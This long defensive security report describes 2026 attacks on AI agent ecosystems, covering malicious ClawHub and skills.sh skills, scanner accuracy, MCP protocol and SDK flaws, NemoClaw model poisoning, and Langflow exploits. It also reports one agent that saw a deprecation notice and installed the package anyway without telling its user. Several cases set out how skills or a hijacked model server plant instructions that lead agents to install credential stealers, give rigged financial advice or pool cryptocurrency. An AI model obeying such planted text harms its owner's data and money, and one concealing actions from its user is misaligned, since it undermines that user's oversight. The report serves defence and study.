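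Malicious skills are hard to detect because traditional scanners look for known malicious code, and a skill's text file may not contain any. An instruction to install a helper program before using the skill looks like normal documentation, and many legitimate skills include one.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026 the security company Koi Security audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of them listed another program as a requirement, and that this program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords from Apple computers. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers.

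Other researchers soon published very different numbers:

| Source of the count | Malicious skills | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February 1 | 341 (12%) | The 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time |
| Bitdefender, early February | About 17% | The skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | 1,184 | All packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi Security, mid-February | 824 (about 8%) | A marketplace that had grown beyond 10,700 skills |
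| An academic scan, February | 157 (0.2%) | 98,380 skills from several platforms, confirmed cases only |

Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because the marketplace grew even faster. Antiy's higher total comes from the repository's history, which can include skills no longer on offer. The academic scan found the lowest share, but it also covered other platforms and counted only confirmed cases. Skills with careless security flaws are much more common than malicious ones. Bhardwaj cites a study of 42,447 skills in which 26.1 per cent had at least one security vulnerability.

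*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy traced its 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publishers, one of which had uploaded 677. To publish, an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers inflated their download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have slowed them, even though nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

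ClawHub began scanning skills in February. Unit 42 then studied the marketplace until May and found five malicious skills still available. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on June 25 in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

Two of the five, both published on May 17, were disguised as assistants for traders and installed password-stealing malware on Macs. They used the same fake requirement as the ClawHavoc skills, a method researchers had publicly described three months earlier. ClawHub's automatic check passed one and returned no verdict on the other.

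The third skill included a file so large that many scanners would skip it. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* had exposed the skill in March, when it had more than 5,000 downloads after 19 days, but people could still download it in mid-May. Removing it would not have required better scanning, because a security company had already named it.

The remaining two skills made money without stealing any passwords. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its author a commission, and the author could change the recommendations at any time after installation. The other instructed agents to pool cryptocurrency in its author's wallet before the launch of a new token, which Unit 42 describes as a pump-and-dump scheme. Both worked by changing what the agent advised or did for its owner, which malware scanners are not built to assess. OpenClaw deleted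 all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Clean copies that later turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 attack that checks made when a skill is published could not have stopped. The attack took place on skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel, rather than on ClawHub. But skills can work with more than one agent, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that almost a third of the dangerous skills Zenity identified abused Claude Code and OpenClaw to deliver malware.

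The attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills, to a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5. At first they were exact copies and harmless, so they could attract users and build a reputation. On July 11 the attacker added setup instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The main files still described ordinary tasks, and the new instructions were in a separate document that an agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip.

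The skills remained malicious for 22 days and appeared on the site's trending list. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. Copies may remain on users' machines.

The same attacker also uploaded malicious packages to PyPI twice that month, with much less success. Amazon's scanner and an independent researcher caught the first package in under two hours, and the researcher caught the second within an hour. Outside companies and volunteers have spent years checking new uploads to PyPI. The skill directories are too new to have much outside checking.

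Zenity's figure of 1.7 million is the sum of the install counters for the whole family of skills, and Zenity says it doesn't know how many people that represents. TechRadar's headline describes the figure as downloads by victims.

The real number is probably much lower, judging by the install counters. On July 11 the trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six together, almost exactly six times as many. Most users therefore probably installed all six at once, and the total counted each of those users six times. Several of the individual counters were later near 300,000, which is a better estimate of how often people installed the set. That figure still includes repeat installations and some from before the skills turned malicious. Not every installation led to a theft, because the agent still had to follow the setup instructions or run the altered software.

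### Vetting by ClawHub

ClawHub added its first outside scanner on February 7, a week after Koi's findings. OneClickClaw, a hosting company, says that ClawHub takes a digital fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal, a database of known malware. If the skill is new to VirusTotal, it gets a scan that includes a language model's analysis of the code.

On June 1 ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and other risks specific to agents. Each skill now also has a card stating what it does and where it came from. ClawHub later added Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) lists it in November alongside SkillSpector and ClawHub's own set of rules.

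A program called ClawScan reviews the evidence and gives each skill a verdict. Its documentation says several scanners and a judge work better together than any one scanner. But ClawHub's *AIG Scanner* page notes that ClawScan doesn't run the skills it reviews. It therefore can't observe what a skill would fetch from elsewhere once installed, and both the ClawHavoc skills and the false financial adviser worked by fetching material this way.

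### How well scanners perform

The scanners seldom agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026) compared three of them on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. All three agreed on 0.69 per cent of all skills. Some disagreement is useful because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it rated malicious.

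Bhardwaj built SkillFortify to replace this kind of guesswork with proof. The tool extracts the commands, web addresses and code from a skill and works out how much access they need, on a scale of none, read, write and admin. If the skill needs more access than it declares, SkillFortify reports a violation. Each operation it finds can raise the estimate but never lower it, so the estimate can't be too low for the operations it has found. Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no violations cannot exceed its declared access through those operations.

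The proof is narrow in scope, as Bhardwaj clearly states. It doesn't cover commands that a skill assembles while running, or plain-language instructions that manipulate the model. It also covers only what a skill can access, not what the skill intends to do with that access. A skill may declare that it needs to read files and use the network, and then use that access to steal a password.

In Bhardwaj's own test of 540 skills, half of them malicious, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The 20 it missed included all eight skills that imitated the name of a private component, because spotting these requires a list of real names to compare against. However, a program had generated all the test skills, and the harmless ones contained nothing that looked suspicious, whereas real skills often run commands and use the network for good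 reasons.

Later tests were harder. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested SkillFortify and a Cisco scanner on a different collection of skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, with and without help from a language model.

| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | Bhardwaj | 93% | 0% |
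| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 55% | 42% |
| Cisco | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Cisco | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco with a language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |

On the harder test, SkillFortify was only somewhat more likely to flag a malicious skill than a harmless one. Cisco's results differ so much between the two studies partly because the studies used different skills and different rules for how many warnings count as a detection. Requiring fewer warnings catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and neither study found a setting that did well on both. Adding the language model made Cisco's results worse on both measures.

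*After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, found that each scanner caught between 22 and 61 per cent of the problem skills. A majority vote among the scanners wasn't reliable either.

Malicious skills are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. ClawHub rated 206 of the 67,453 skills in Koc and Paz's data as malicious, or about 0.3 per cent. A scanner that caught 91 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 55 per cent of the rest would find about 190 malicious skills and raise about 37,000 false alarms. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, but a scanner that wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of harmless skills would still raise over 3,000 false alarms.

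Steinberger reports that in one month the OpenClaw team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. The number of skills nearly doubled between March and July, so people can't read them all. The scanners are most useful for deciding which skills a person should look at first, and a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

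### The Trail of Bits audit and version 2.0

The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw's own code under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the results, which OpenClaw published in September. The auditors used AI to search for flaws, reviewed the findings themselves and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. OpenAI says engineers in the programme check findings before passing them to a project, so the maintainers don't have to deal with more invalid reports like the earlier 746.

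A recurring fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next, or were out of date by the time the agent acted on them. Most programs check a user's permission and act on it at once, but an agent may work on a request for hours and pass parts of it to other agents. Suppose an owner lets an agent read a shared folder, the agent starts a second process to summarise it, and the owner then withdraws the permission. If the second process relies on the original check, it will keep reading the folder. At LiteLLM and Cline, staff failed to revoke a credential, whereas with this fault a running task might keep its access even after the owner had properly revoked it. The remedy is to check permission again at each action.

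The auditors also found cases where OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. The project had already fixed one such flaw in the spring. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes how the sandbox checked a file's location and then read the file in a separate step. An attacker who exploited the gap between the two steps could read files outside the sandbox.

OpenClaw fixed all the findings that required action in two releases, including 2026.8.1, better known as version 2.0. That version came out on August 30, and The Register harshly criticized its security in a review the next day. The sandbox was off by default, and OpenClaw still stored passwords and keys unencrypted. A new feature let several people share a session without network or file-system boundaries between them.

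The audit and the review don't contradict each other, because an audit mostly finds places where software fails to enforce its own rules, while The Register was criticising the rules. Even if every flaw were fixed, a malicious skill could still reach whatever the agent can when the sandbox is off. The complaint about the sandbox is probably the more serious of the two about version 2.0. Encrypting the keys would protect them if someone copied the disk, but an agent that works unattended must be able to decrypt them, and malware running under the same account might be able to as well.

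### One trusted person per agent

Steinberger acknowledges in the post that "nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default." OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent", and sharing an agent with untrusted people gives them the agent's access too. Groups should use separate agents with separate credentials and turn on sandboxing.

This policy determines which reports the project accepts as flaws. The project has fixed bugs that let attackers bypass the login, the sandbox or the approval of commands. It rejects reports that the agent runs commands, that plugins run code, or that someone with a stolen token can misuse the agent, because OpenClaw is supposed to work that way. This is reasonable for a program with a single trusted user. But the policy is about who gives the agent orders, and much of the danger comes from text written by other people.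 Even an owner who never shares the agent receives email from strangers and installs skills that strangers wrote.

The February paper *Agents of Chaos* reports serious failures in six OpenClaw agents that twenty researchers attacked for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and ran them without a sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". His objection is fair about the administrator rights and the guardrails, but weaker about the sandbox, which was still off by default in version 2.0, six months later.

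The policy suits workplaces badly, because an office computer usually gives access to other people's data. In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of data leaks and unauthorised deletion, as well as its energy use. The restrictions were not a national ban. At the time, several local governments were offering support to companies that built on OpenClaw, and Tencent later assigned full-time staff to work on the agent's security.

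### NemoClaw: a protective layer with its own flaw

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox. Owners can also run the language model on their own computer, so their prompts and code never go to an outside company.

That option required the agent to connect to a program outside its sandbox, Ollama, which ran the model. Ollama normally accepts connections only from its own machine, so NemoClaw let the agent connect by setting Ollama to accept connections from any network. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) found that this setting also switched off one of Ollama's two defences against malicious websites, and that the other was not enough. Ollama also has no password. NemoClaw's installer nevertheless displayed a message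 suggesting that Ollama was available only locally.

The researchers showed that one visit to a malicious website could give an attacker control of the model server. The attacker could then add instructions to everything the agent sent to the model. The instructions would persist in later conversations and be invisible to both the agent and its owner.

The sandbox kept working throughout and still limited what the agent could do to the computer. But an attacker who controls the model can use whatever the owner has connected to the agent, such as a code repository or a company chat. Itach and Luz conclude that those connections, not the sandbox's boundary, determine how much damage an attack can do.

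NVIDIA released a patch on August 25 and rated the flaw's severity 8.1. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lists NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25 as affected. The security company Aviatrix says instead that the fix came in version 0.0.35, for Linux and macOS only, and that Windows users received just a warning. Until NVIDIA clears this up, Windows users would be wise to assume their installations are still vulnerable.

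## The Model Context Protocol: weaknesses in the connectors between agents and services

Agents reach many of their owners' services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the official MCP software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month in July 2026, four times the number at the start of the year.

MCP is only a set of rules for exchanging messages. A connection may be unsafe because of a gap in those rules, a mistake in an official software development kit or in the agent's own software, or the server the user has connected. Different people have to fix each kind of problem, and they disagree about who should do what.

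### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The client is the part of an agent's software that connects to MCP servers. A local server is a program that the client starts on the user's computer, where it runs with the user's permissions. The client and local server usually communicate through stdio, a direct channel between programs on one machine. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and communicates over the web, so it usually needs a way to check who is connecting.

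Suppose a user has connected a remote calendar server and asks the agent to book a meeting. The client queries the server for its login service and sends the user there to approve the connection. The login service issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request. The client then requests a list of tools from the server and puts their names and descriptions into the model's input. The model picks the tool for creating events and fills in the date and guests. The client sends this call to the server, which creates the event and returns a result for the model to read.

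Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so an agent that never asks for approval can still comply with the specification.

The user has to trust the server in several ways. A local server's code can do anything the user can, and a remote server's code can do anything with the data it receives. The model treats the server's tool descriptions as instructions. The server also specifies which login service the client sends credentials to. The publisher can later change the code, the descriptions or the login service without the user noticing.

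In 2025 the publisher of postmark-mcp, a server for sending email, added a single line of code that sent him a blind copy of every email users sent through it. He had copied the rest of the code from a legitimate project. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, people downloaded the package about 1,500 times a week. The security company Bishop Fox cites the case as evidence that a package with a clean history may later become malicious, and advises companies to review each new version before they update.

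### What the protocol leaves open

A tool that is safe by itself can be dangerous when combined with others. The software developer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. MCP makes it easy to combine all three from different servers, and a server's developer can't know what else a user will connect. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Unit 42 connected five servers to one agent and found that 78.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Text from one compromised server can influence the agent's calls to all the others.

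Since March 2025, servers have been able to label their tools with hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or can delete it. A client might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool that only reads. But a malicious server can label a destructive tool as harmless, so clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) say that hints can't enforce anything and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use a sandbox or network controls. Proposals for labels about trust and sensitive data were still drafts in spring 2026.

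The rules for logging in have changed much more:

| Version | Main change to logins |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules, so each developer decided how to check who was connecting |
| March 2025 | A framework based on the OAuth standard |
| June 2025 | Clients must request tokens for one particular server, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another service |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves to login services |
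| July 2026 | Clients must check the login service's name if it gives one, and must not reuse credentials with a different login service |

MCP has had a standard way to verify callers since March 2025, so Dhamsania's claim that it "never standardized how you prove who's calling" was true at launch but is now out of date. But servers built in the first year may still follow the old assumptions, and a server can still operate without any login. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April, though the count doesn't show how many lacked a login.

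The July 2026 check defends against mix-up attacks. An agent may use many servers with different login services, and a malicious login service can try to make the client hand over a code that an honest one issued. The Agentic AI Foundation says the new check "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks", but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) only recommends that login services include their name in the response, and clients have to check the name only if it is there. The official guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, acknowledges that the check gives no protection when an honest service leaves its name out. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the maintainers say they expect a future version to make clients reject responses without a name.

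The July version also removed sessions, which let a server keep information about a client between requests. A server that needs to keep something, such as a shopping basket, can now give the model an identifier to send back with later requests. Kale warns that someone who steals this identifier through prompt injection has "a valid credential", though this is true only if the server doesn't check who is using it. The official guidance requires servers with logins to check this, but each developer still has to build the check.

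### Flaws in the official kits

In September 2026 the maintainers of the official Python kit disclosed that a malicious server could steal the credentials an application used to log in to a genuine service. The kit did not always check the server's response about which login service to use, so the server could direct the client to one that an attacker controlled. The client would then send the attacker the application's secret, the user's approval code and the one-time proof meant to make a stolen code useless.

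According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the security company Cycode found the flaw and showed in a test that an attacker could exchange the stolen credentials for a working token with the same permissions as the application. The flaw's severity score was 7.5 for applications that log in without a person and 6.5 for those where someone has to start the sign-in. Cycode says that person would see the genuine login page and have no reason to suspect anything.

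The flaw affected only applications that used the kit's own login functions and connected to a remote server they didn't fully control. The fixed versions came out on September 7, but they don't protect applications that log in without a person until the developer also specifies which login service the credentials belong to. The updated 1.x version issues a warning about this, but Python hides that kind of warning by default.

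The underlying weakness was already known. A researcher publishing as felixbillieres had reported it to Anthropic by early 2026. Anthropic confirmed that the attack was viable but closed the report as a duplicate. A public request to make the missing check mandatory was already open.

On October 20 the maintainers published five flaws in the official TypeScript kit. Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*, explains that for three of them, developers must change their own code or settings as well as install the update:

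- A server could send one user's answer to another. Clients number their requests from zero, so two of them often use the same number, and a server that handled both through one shared connection object could confuse them. Examples in the official packages had set servers up this way.
- A server could accept a token that the login service had issued for a different service.
- One large request could crash a server by using up its memory, and the sender didn't need a login.

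The update stops the mixed-up answers by preventing the object from being shared, so an affected server stops working until its developer fixes it. The new token check and size limit are off by default. A developer who installs the update and does nothing else remains exposed to the two flaws they address, and the server keeps running normally.

The update is enough to fix the other two flaws. With one of them, a client could send its keys to an unrelated website if a server redirected it there. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists the same flaw in the Python kit.

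### OpenCode: a fault in the client

OpenCode is a coding agent made by Anomaly. When a developer signed in to a remote MCP server, the server supplied the address of the login page. On Windows, OpenCode opened the page by inserting the address into a system command without sanitizing it. A malicious server could therefore supply an address that also ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine, with the developer's full access.

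The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that Pillar Security found the flaw and told Anomaly on August 29. The same mistake had appeared in another MCP tool, mcp-remote, in July 2025. The protocol's official guidance already forbade clients to open login addresses through system commands. The faulty component came from an old version of a package, which OpenCode was still using although the maintainers had fixed the component in a newer version.

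Anomaly fixed the flaw on September 28 and described the change as routine maintenance. It published no security advisory and did not request a CVE number, so vulnerability scanners won't warn users who still have an affected version. When Pillar asked it to reconsider, Anomaly said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Under its security policy, servers a user has configured are "outside our trust boundary".

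This position is reasonable for local servers, which already run code on the user's machine, but much weaker for remote ones. A developer who connects a remote server has agreed to send it some data, not to let it control their computer, and someone else may later take over a server that was safe when the developer connected it. Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 still seems too high, because scores at that level normally describe attacks that require no action from the victim, and here the developer had to add the server and start the sign-in.

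### A survey of 15,465 servers

OX Security, which sells application security software, examined where public MCP servers run. Its research lead describes the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX contributed to The Hacker News. The researchers collected 15,465 listings from five registries and reduced them to 5,095 different hostnames, the names computers use to find each other on the internet.

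About 15.6 per cent of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to companies with rules about where their data may go, but it isn't a security flaw, and many European companies would prefer a server outside the United States. Another 0.45 per cent, or about 23 hostnames, used services that make a personal computer reachable from the internet, so those servers were probably running in people's homes.

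A further 2.3 per cent of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server, and could answer with whatever tools and descriptions they chose. These six are only about 0.1 per cent of all the hostnames, but they are the survey's most worrying finding because an attacker could take one over cheaply and without breaking in.

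The survey doesn't show how many servers are malicious or badly written. Reading the published code wouldn't fully answer that question either, because a remote server can run different code from what its developer published.

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examined published code, using AI agents to search about 19,000 servers for flaws. The first agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. An agent using a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted only 438, or 19 per cent. If that agent judged correctly, the original count was about six times too high, even before people reviewed the results. Still, attackers may need only one serious flaw, and they have breached a hosting company through its own MCP server.

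### Abandoned servers

Coding agents sometimes install servers that nobody maintains. Glow Labs, part of a security company, studied records of real coding sessions and found agents installing or suggesting old servers that Anthropic had published as examples. In one session, a developer wanted a connection to GitHub, and the agent chose an abandoned server over the one that GitHub maintains. The problem occurred in several agents, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

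Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that in 98 per cent of the sessions Glow examined, the agent appeared to have taken the abandoned server's name from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the figure does not measure how often agents choose one.

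Glow found four high-severity flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. If the agent reads a planted instruction, an attacker can use the server to run any command on the computer, even though the user approved only web browsing. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw. Glow has not seen anyone exploit it.

People and programs have downloaded these packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Many of those downloads probably came from old configurations and repeated automatic starts, so the total is weak evidence of what agents choose. It does show that people keep using packages after they are abandoned.

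Telling the agent to check before installing may not help. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a deprecation notice, and installed the package anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that agent makers could block such packages, but every maker would have to do it. Retraining models to forget the names would be expensive, and new names will go out of date too. Cohen thinks only fixing the old servers would protect people who keep using them. Security companies could also block the packages before they run, a remedy Glow has a commercial interest in recommending.

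### Pinned servers that still changed

A user who pins a server to an exact version may still receive new code through its dependencies. James Lagermann of Corelight, which sells network monitoring, studied a pinned server on an administrator's computer in the company's lab. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP kit.

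The agent started the server with a tool that downloads a Python package and runs it in one step. The server's developers had published a file listing the exact version and hash of every dependency, but the tool did not use that file. Whenever the tool rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded the newest version of each dependency that the server allowed.

The changes Corelight saw were ordinary updates, not attacks. The tool rebuilt the environment about every two days. If an attacker had poisoned one of those dependencies for two and a half hours, as happened to LiteLLM in March, one computer would have had roughly a 5 per cent chance of fetching the malicious release. A company with a hundred such computers could expect about five infections. On Corelight's computer, the malware would have had access to the firewall and ten other management systems.

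Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended setup for 23 of them would fetch unpinned dependencies at every start, installation or image build. The sample was small and not random, but the fault was in the official instructions, so users who followed them carefully would have reproduced it.

Lagermann's team also froze five servers by installing every dependency once from a list of exact hashes and turning off updates. The agents started them 457 times over the next two weeks, and none of the installed packages changed. However, someone then had to keep the packages up to date. On one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the automatic tool would have fetched that day, and some of those 40 were important for security.

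### Fake servers on GitHub

The security company Apiiro reported a campaign in late November 2026 that used fake MCP servers to steal cryptocurrency. The servers posed as tools for traders on the exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to copy one from GitHub and connect it to an agent such as Claude or Cursor. On a Windows computer, it then installed a password stealer and a program that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers'.

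The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the malware started as soon as the agent launched the server, before the agent had called any tool, so a user who carefully approved each tool call couldn't have stopped it. The attack didn't use prompt injection or exploit a flaw in the agent. Scanners that check package registries wouldn't have detected it, since users copied the code directly from GitHub.

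The attackers made their projects look popular and active. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be fake, and a bot had written nearly all the code changes. One of the campaign's repositories was the top result in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November, though victims' losses may differ from that total. Apiiro didn't publish the number of victims.

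The security company Island found a larger campaign, with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Those fakes appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues, where users could have found them without searching GitHub. Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware* describes an earlier case in which attackers copied a server for Oura health data, supported it with a network of fake developers and submitted it to registries.

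### Who should make connections safe

OX Security wants the protocol and its official development kits to be safe by default. Its main complaint is about local connections. To start a local server, a client runs a command from its settings, so anyone who can change those settings can make it run any command. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* calls this a systemic flaw at the core of MCP. The company reports that Anthropic and the developers of LangChain and FastMCP replied that the software was working as designed. The official guidance also states that stdio, the transport used for these local connections, "is not inherently vulnerable".

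The maintainers have a point, because a feature for starting programs has to run commands. The danger arises when an application lets outsiders write the command. But OX Security has reported more than 30 such problems in tools including LangChain and LiteLLM, leading to at least ten CVEs. When so many experienced teams make the same mistake, a safer default in the kit would probably prevent more harm than another warning. OX's figures of 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers are poor evidence of the scale of the problem, because they include applications that never give outsiders access to the settings.

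The case for safe defaults is strongest where the maintainers have already decided what safe software must do. The official guidance requires servers to reject tokens issued for other services, yet the TypeScript kit leaves that check off. The Python kit also shipped without its protection against DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a malicious website reach a server on the visitor's own computer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) rates the severity of that omission at 7.6. The developer has to specify which server a token should be for before a kit can check it, but the kit could refuse to start until the developer does. The maintainers accepted that kind of disruption when they stopped servers from mixing up users' answers.

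Developers would still have to do their share of the work even with better defaults. The security group OWASP lists ten main risks for MCP, and Dhamsania notes that only two involve the text an agent reads. The other eight concern credentials, permissions and other infrastructure that each organisation sets up for itself. The Agentic AI Foundation says even the July 2026 login changes apply ideas that OAuth services have used for years.

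Abandoning MCP wouldn't necessarily make agents safer. Willison argues that the protocol helps operators control which services an agent can reach, keep keys away from the agent and record what it does. These controls add little protection if the agent has an unrestricted command line and internet access, because it can contact services directly.

Registries could screen submissions more carefully, and a few have started to. When OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces, nine accepted it without review, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it. After Corelight reported its findings, a company that hosts an exchange for AI agents began checking submissions for dependencies that can change without warning.

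## Langflow and Mittwald: attacks on agent services open to the internet

An attacker who can reach an agent service over the internet may need only a flaw in the service or a missing login to get in, not a poisoned package or a malicious skill. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, has had flaws that let strangers in without an account, and attackers have repeatedly exploited them. In October 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in an MCP server run by the German web host Mittwald and compromised 56 customer projects.

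### Why an open Langflow server is dangerous

Langflow users build an agent by joining ready-made components into a workflow on the screen, with little programming. One component might query a database and pass the result to another that sends it to a language model. Users can also write their own components in Python, which Langflow runs on the server.

Langflow runs users' code on its server by design, whereas a visitor to most web applications can run code on the server only by exploiting a serious bug. Langflow's login is therefore often all that stops a stranger from taking over the server.

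The server also stores the keys that workflows need to query databases and call models. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, warns in *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* that an intruder could reach the "data and secrets available to that process". As with OpenClaw, encrypting the keys offers little protection against someone who controls the machine. The encryption was also weaker than it should have been for some users, because Langflow used a random number generator unsuited to cryptography when it made encryption keys from secrets shorter than 32 characters, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access*.

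An attacker who takes over a Langflow server can therefore steal the same kinds of keys as one who breaks into an AI gateway, and can also run code on the server.

### The flaws attackers have used

CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the Langflow feature that checks users' Python code, let anyone who could reach a server run code on it without logging in. It affected every version before 1.3.0 and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the flaw was published on April 7, 2025, and CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on May 5, so attackers had begun exploiting it within four weeks of publication.

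Attackers exploited another flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-33017, soon after its disclosure in March 2026. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-33017)* lists Langflow 1.9.0 as the first fixed version. It came out at least two weeks after the disclosure, on April 14, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Until then, blocking outside access to the server was probably the safest protection.

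In July IBM disclosed two more flaws with scores of 9.8. One, announced on July 14, was a credential built into Langflow's code (IBM, 2026). The other, published three days later, was in Langflow's automatic login, and attackers soon combined it with a second flaw to run code.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Became public | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Before 1.3.0 | April 7, 2025 | CISA listed it on May 5, 2025 |
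| CVE-2026-33017 | 1.8.1 and earlier | March 2026 | Attackers used it soon after disclosure |
| CVE-2026-9103 (automatic login) | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | July 17, 2026 | CISA listed the combined attack, CVE-2026-9198, on August 4, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | IBM bulletin of October 28, 2026 | No reported attacks by November 3, 2026 |

By the end of October, CISA had listed six Langflow flaws. That count is stronger evidence of danger than the total number of flaws on record, which depends partly on how hard people look for them. On October 29, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws. A batch that large may come from a careful search, and most of those flaws may never be used in an attack.

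### A convenience login that kept causing trouble

Langflow's automatic login saves developers from typing a password while they work on their own computers. When it is on, every visitor gets administrator access. The developers warn in the code that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", but they left it on by default for years.

According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), a Langflow server open to the internet gave anyone who could reach it a long-lived token with full administrative access. An attacker could then run code through a flaw in the code-checking feature. The same feature had failed in 2025, when it didn't require a login. By July 2026 it did, but Langflow logged everyone in automatically.

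CISA listed the combined attack 18 days after the login flaw became public. Later in August, Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) noted that working examples of the attack were also public, so even attackers with little skill could attempt it.

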